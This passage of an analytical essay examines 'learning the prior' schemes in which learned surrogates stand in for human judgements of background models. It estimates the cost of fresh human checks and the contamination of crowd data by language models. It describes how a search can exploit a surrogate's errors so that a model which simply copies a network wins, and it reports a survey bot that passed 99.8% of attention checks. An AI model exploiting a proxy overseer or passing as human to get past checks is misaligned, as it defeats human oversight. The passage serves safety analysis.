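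An example with invented numbers shows how a surrogate's error can change which background model wins. Suppose the best readable background model has a log prior of −20, and the surrogate predicts this correctly. A rival consists of an instruction to copy the output of a large network, and it fits D better by 10 nats. People would find it absurd and give it a log prior of −40, so it would lose by 10 nats under their judgement. Nothing like it was in the surrogate's training data, but it is written in the same measured prose as background models that people liked, so the surrogate gives it −15 and it wins by 15 nats. One such error among millions of candidates is enough to make a search choose the wrong model, because the search favours candidates that the surrogate overrates.

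All the surrogates described above depend heavily on an existing network. Muttenthaler and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the teacher's transformation close to a simple rescaling, so that pictures the original network places close together stay close. This is sensible for photographs, but the teacher mostly follows the network where people's answers give no guidance. Centaur inherits nearly all its parameters from Llama. The network that learned to match A's and B's is an example of how such a surrogate can fail, as it was right somewhat beyond its training examples and then steadily wrong. SCORE's automated raters apparently did even worse.

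A network trained on human photographs and text may have a much less alien bias than an untrained one. The lizards moved to the right place even though people had judged only 1,854 objects. Surrogates may therefore make fewer bizarre errors than the argument implies, but nobody has measured how many they make on hypotheses that a search selected for their high scores.

### Fresh judgements as the search moves

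Christiano proposed continuing to ask people for judgments as the search proceeds, and retraining the surrogate on their answers. In the example, people would see the instruction to copy a network as soon as it ranked highest, and the surrogate would learn to score anything similar lower. The surrogate only has to be right about the hypotheses the search is currently considering.

This is a good reply, but it turns a one-time data collection expense into a recurring one. At the rates in the earlier budget, 100 rounds of 1,000 judgements would cost $100,000 for quick comparisons or $6 million for groups of four. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money, because each round has to wait for the one before. At one round a week, 100 rounds would take about two years. No experiment shows how many rounds a search would need.

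Which candidates people judge also matters. If the surrogate badly overrates one candidate in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. A search for the highest scores will still find such candidates. People therefore have to judge the top-scoring candidates as well as a random sample, which is still needed to estimate the surrogate's average error.

Errors in conditional judgements are harder to control, because even an error of a tenth of one percent per question matters once it accumulates over D. Detecting an error that small for one background model would require comparing the surrogate with people, whose own answers vary. If each answer has a random error of 0.4 nats, as in the experiments on repeated questions near 50%, reducing the standard error to half the surrogate's error takes 640,000 judgements. At 30 seconds each, that is about 5,300 hours.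 Answers to easier questions would vary less and require fewer judgements, but a project could still run this check for only a handful of finalists.

Retraining can't remove mistakes that people make themselves. If a background model misleads its readers, the surrogate will learn to make the same mistakes. And if Z is too long for people to judge unaided, they will need help from other AI systems, whose biases could then enter the judgements.

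### Human answers that come from machines

Fresh judgements only solve the problem if people make them themselves. In 2023, when chatbots were still new, Veniamin Veselovsky, Manoel Horta Ribeiro and Robert West paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts, and estimated that 33% to 46% of them had used a language model. In a later experiment, Veselovsky and other colleagues roughly halved language model use by asking workers to avoid it and by making copying and pasting harder. Workers would be less tempted to use a language model to pick one of two options than to write a summary, but reading two background models of several pages each is the sort of work people like to delegate.

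Some online survey respondents may not be people. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built a program that uses a language model to complete online surveys as an invented person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the trick questions researchers use to catch careless or automated answers.

This contamination is worse than ordinary carelessness, because Zou and Liu's results suggest that different companies' models can make nearly the same errors. Suppose a third of the answers come from language models that all overrate some hypothesis by 3 nats. The average log prior is then 1 nat too high, and hiring more workers from the same pool will not bring it down. A check that discards unusual answers would make things worse, because it would discard more of the human answers, which vary more than the models' do. The surrogate would end up trained on language models' answers that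 everyone believed came from people.

AI can also influence people who make their own judgements. In an experiment with 991 participants, Philipp Schoenegger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues let people consult an assistant, built on a now-outdated language model, while making forecasts. One version gave careful advice, and the other was deliberately overconfident and ignored base rates. With either version, people's forecasts were 24% to 28% more accurate than those of a control group whose weaker assistant offered no numbers. The advice evidently changed people's estimates, so a surrogate trained on those forecasts would have learned partly from the assistant.

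A ban on AI would protect the data, but background models would have to stay short enough for people to judge alone. Christiano's larger versions of Z depend on AI assistance, so a project using them would have to control that assistance rather than ban it. The project could supply the assistant itself, record all of its output to each judge, and have other people judge a sample of the same items without it in a supervised room. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how far the assistant had moved the prior.
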